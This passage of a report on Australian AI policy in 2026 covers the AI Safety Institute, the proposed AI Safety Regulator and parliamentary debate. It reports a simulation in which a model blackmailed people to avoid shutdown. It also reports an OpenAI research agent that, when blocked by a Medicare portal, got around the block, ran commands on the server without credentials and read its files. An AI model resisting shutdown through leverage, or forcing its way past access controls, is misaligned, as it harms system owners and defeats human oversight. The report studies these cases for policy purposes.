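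The size of the budget also intensifies the disagreement about what the institute should work on. Saeri wanted it to focus on catastrophic risks, while others wanted it to work on scams, discrimination and unsafe products. Conroy told the AI Safety Forum in Sydney in July that she planned to cover both. An institute with as much funding as Britain's could probably do that, but one with A$7.5 million a year will have to neglect some of this work.

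### The institute's first weeks

Charlton gave the fullest account of the institute's work at the same forum (*AI Safety Forum*). He said its staff included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, and that Professor Paul Salmon would join that month to lead its research on safety science. So the institute had been able to hire specialists on its budget, though he did not say how many. In May, Australia had also signed agreements with Britain and Canada that give the institute access to their testing methods and expertise.

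He described two research projects. In the first, the staff were working with the Gradient Institute to study what happens when many AI agents interact. A group of agents can fail even if each one follows its own rules, much as careful drivers can end up in a traffic jam, and a malicious instruction given to one agent may spread to the others. CSIRO leads the second project, with help from the institute and British partners, and is studying how people can supervise and check highly capable systems. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

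The speech also went much further on loss of control than the government's response to the Senate had three months earlier. Charlton called misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, the most important frontier risk. He described a simulation in which a model chose blackmail in 96 per cent of trials to avoid being shut down. By July, Jay's complaint that ministers did not engage with the subject was no longer true.

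Charlton said the institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI" and had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. But he named no model or developer and gave no results, so his audience could not tell whether the institute had tested an unreleased model or a publicly available one.

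## Pocock's case for stronger rules in the second half of 2026

Seven months after dropping the mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan, the government again promised binding rules, but on different subjects. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026). He also created an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the design of the standards, and aimed to bring a bill to parliament early in 2027.

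The standards Albanese described were mostly about data centres and copyright. Large new data centres would have to pay for their grid connections, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and minimise their water use. AI companies would not be allowed to train models on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist controlled the use and the price. Albanese proposed no duties for how companies build, test or release models, and he did not mention the AI Safety Institute. He said the government did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment.

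*Australia is changing course on AI* (Kuang, 2026), published by SBS News, described the announcement as a shift away from the government's light-touch approach. Greens senator Shoebridge complained that the new office would have no statutory powers and that Albanese had offered only "a single door in his office". Opposition leader Angus Taylor thought the office was "more bureaucracy". Shoebridge was right about the office, but the standards were to have the force of law. Their weakness was that they contained so little about the safety of models. An AI agent had broken into an Australian government website four weeks before the announcement, and nobody in the government knew.

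### The Medicare breach

Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and runs an online portal for statistics such as spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into the portal while researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

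After the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later said the data was aggregated and had since become public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

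The government was angrier about how it found out. OpenAI's security team, reviewing billions of past agent runs, had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, and it used an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the Australian AISI learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

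Albanese disclosed it in New York on 24 September. He said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was also unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

The Australian AISI had opened 17 days before the breach. It had no power to make OpenAI report anything, and Services Australia did not involve it while checking the company's email. Albanese set up a taskforce to review the incident and gave the institute a place on it, alongside the Office of AI and the cybersecurity agencies. He also said the lessons would inform the standards legislation, so a bill that had mainly concerned data centres would now have to deal with how models behave.

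### The proposed AI Safety Regulator

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and announced its plan for an AI Safety Regulator. The regulator would enforce six duties on frontier AI companies, which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models. To operate in Australia, a company would have to:

- maintain security controls during both development and deployment
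- take responsibility for managing serious risks from its models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish its safety and security framework
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

A company that failed to comply would face "significant" penalties. The government did not say how large the penalties would be or when it would introduce the bill, and said it would consult further before releasing more detail.

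White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the plan as the government's response to the Medicare breach. The breach is probably the main reason for the plan, though The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also describes wider unease after a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

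The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but some only commit it to considering new rules. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review asks officials to consider rules on reporting incidents but creates no new duty. Officials will also examine a "failure to prevent" offence and, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), criminal penalties for egregious non-compliance. These ideas are separate from the six duties, so the government has said it will legislate for incident reporting but has only agreed to consider criminal liability.

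The regulator would work with the Australian AISI, which would remain separate. White reports that together they would provide technical oversight and monitor companies' compliance. This would address the institute's main weakness, because developers that now let outsiders test their models voluntarily would be legally required to do so. How much the institute gains depends on who carries out the independent evaluations and whether they happen before a model's release. If its own staff do them, they could get the early access that Britain's institute spent years building relationships to get. If developers can hire private evaluators instead, the institute might only see the results. Working closely with an enforcement body could also make companies more guarded with the institute's scientists, as Pralle and colleagues feared in Germany.

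The six duties would revive part of Pocock's 2024 call for mandatory guardrails. They are narrower because they would bind frontier developers and leave other high-risk uses of AI to existing law.

Two academics quoted in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) welcomed the plan but found gaps in it. Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, called it a "genuinely good first step". But he argued that the Medicare breach was a failure of permissions before it was one of reporting, because OpenAI had given an agent a vague goal and no instruction to stop when something blocked it. He wants companies to document what each deployed agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. He also wants to require agents to stop and report back when denied access.

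The timeline of the breach supports Arora's point about reporting. OpenAI may have taken nearly eight weeks to find the breach, and it then took at least four more to report it. A strict deadline that started at discovery would have removed most of the reporting delay, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. Arora also asks for limits on every "deployed" agent, but the one that got into the portal was an internal research agent, so a rule limited to products on the market would not have covered it. The proposed duty to maintain security controls during development would address the problem more directly.

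Geoff Webb, also of Monash, wanted the law to make clear that the creators and deployers of AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. The six duties do not settle this question of liability. A regulator could fine a company for poor security without anyone compensating a person or business that the company's agent had harmed.

### The Joint Select Committee and its letter

Parliament had already set up its own inquiry, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, by the time Albanese disclosed the breach, and he referred the incident to it. The committee had members from both houses, and both major parties took some credit for creating it. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) said on 20 August that the government had backed "the Opposition's initiative". Albanese told reporters in September that "we've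 established" the committee.

Labor's Jo Briskey chaired the committee, and Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam, who had signed the August statement, was her co-chair. Pocock took part as a crossbencher. The shared leadership made it easier for Labor and the Coalition to agree on a national approach, but it also meant that both leaders came from parties Pocock thought were too eager for investment.

On 13 October, during a week of hearings in Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the committee sent Albanese an open letter of more than six pages with early advice. The committee urged the government to change copyright settings so that Australian creators kept control of their work and companies paid for using it. It also recommended more investment in AI infrastructure and closer oversight of government systems to reduce the risk of data breaches.

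Pocock said that the prime minister's office had checked and marked up a copy of the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP reported in *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (The Queenslander, 2026) that it had seen the markings. A senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Pocock told AAP he was worried that the committee's work "is being used to serve a political purpose" instead of providing real scrutiny.

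Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was still working independently. Briskey said not every member agreed with its overall approach, but they had reached consensus on the letter. She praised the cooperation between government, opposition and crossbench as a way of "getting above politics".

The marked copy is good evidence that Albanese's office commented on advice addressed to Albanese before he officially received it. That is awkward for a committee meant to scrutinise the government. The copy doesn't prove that the office changed the advice. That would require comparing the draft the adviser saw with the letter the committee sent, and AAP did not report a comparison. Briskey's answer was not very strong either, because members can agree on a text without knowing who else has read it.

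### The final report and Pocock's dissent

The committee delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, in late November. It supported the proposed AI Safety Regulator and noted that Albanese had already announced it, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also called for a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI permanently. Other recommendations covered consulting workers before an employer introduces AI and helping small businesses adopt it. The government does not have to follow any of the recommendations.

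The new committee could be useful to Pocock because it could follow the institute, the regulator and the companies together. Whether it did so would depend on who controlled it, as the dispute over the letter had just shown.

Pocock attached a 69-page dissenting report. The Coalition members had dissented in 2024, but this time the two major parties largely agreed. Pocock said their recommendations were "completely silent" on some issues of concern to the community and too weak on others.

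CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, reports that Pocock wanted stricter safeguards and accused the major parties of not taking the risks of AI seriously. The specific demands it lists are about data centres and copyright. His 2024 recommendations had covered copyright but not data centres.

The main new demand was a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue. Pocock had floated the levy in October and estimated that it would raise $500 million, according to The Point, a news site run by the Australia Institute think tank. His estimate implies data centre revenue of about $10 billion. Pocock compared the proceeds with what Australia spends each year on new social and affordable housing through a federal fund. The proceeds would be more than 60 times the Australian AISI's average annual budget.

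He also wanted a pause on all data centre approvals until strict rules were in force. Those rules would stop operators from using gas as their main power source, limit diesel generators and preserve a role for local councils in decisions. They would also cover existing data centres and those under construction. The Greens had also called for a moratorium on new data centres until the government had enforceable standards.

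On copyright, Pocock opposed any change to the existing law and wanted the government to enforce it and help creators negotiate licences. The committee recommended an easier way to enforce payment when AI companies train on creators' work, with penalties for companies that did not comply. Both positions would have the companies pay, but they seem to differ on consent, because a new payment scheme could guarantee artists a fee while weakening their right to refuse. Pocock said the government should not alter the law without full public consultation and the agreement of most rights holders.

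### Does investment give Australia influence?

A disagreement about bargaining power underlies these demands. Albanese argued in July that AI companies need Australian land, energy and computing power, so "we can set the terms". If Australia hung back, he said, others would write the rules. Marles told reporters in November that Australia had to engage with the technology to maximise both its agency and the benefits. Duniam warned in October that the government had limited time to act if it did not want big technology companies or foreign powers to dictate to it.

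Pocock dismissed this as "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'". He accused Labor and the Coalition of being "hellbent" on attracting data centres and frontier model training for an "investment sugar hit". In his view, Australians were already losing jobs to the boom, which was also raising building costs and putting pressure on interest rates. Albanese had been more positive about jobs in July, citing government research that found high graduate employment and growth in software and technology work.

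Albanese's argument about leverage supports Pocock's proposed pause better than it supports approving projects quickly. Albanese said Australia could not wait until "companies have built whatever they want" and then try to reopen negotiations. So Australia has the most bargaining power before it approves a project, but the government did not plan to bring its standards to parliament until 2027. Australia gives up some of that power with each project it approves in the meantime. The Point cites an ABC report that some larger AI data centres would escape the new rules because the government did not expect to apply them retrospectively.

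A pause may also lead companies to build outside Australia. The size of the investment they are offering gives them leverage over the government. Kuang reports that Anthropic had lobbied for clarity on copyright law in exchange for investing $21.6 billion. Jacqui Lambie, a senator from Tasmania, told parliament she had heard that technology companies were threatening to withhold data centres unless they got a deal on copyright.

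It is also unclear how hosting data centres would give Australia a say over the models themselves. The terms Albanese set out in July covered power, water, location and creative work. The government could gain practical leverage by making early access to models for the Australian AISI's testers a condition of approving a frontier developer's data centre. Neither Albanese's speech nor the demands that CPA reports from Pocock's dissent included this condition.
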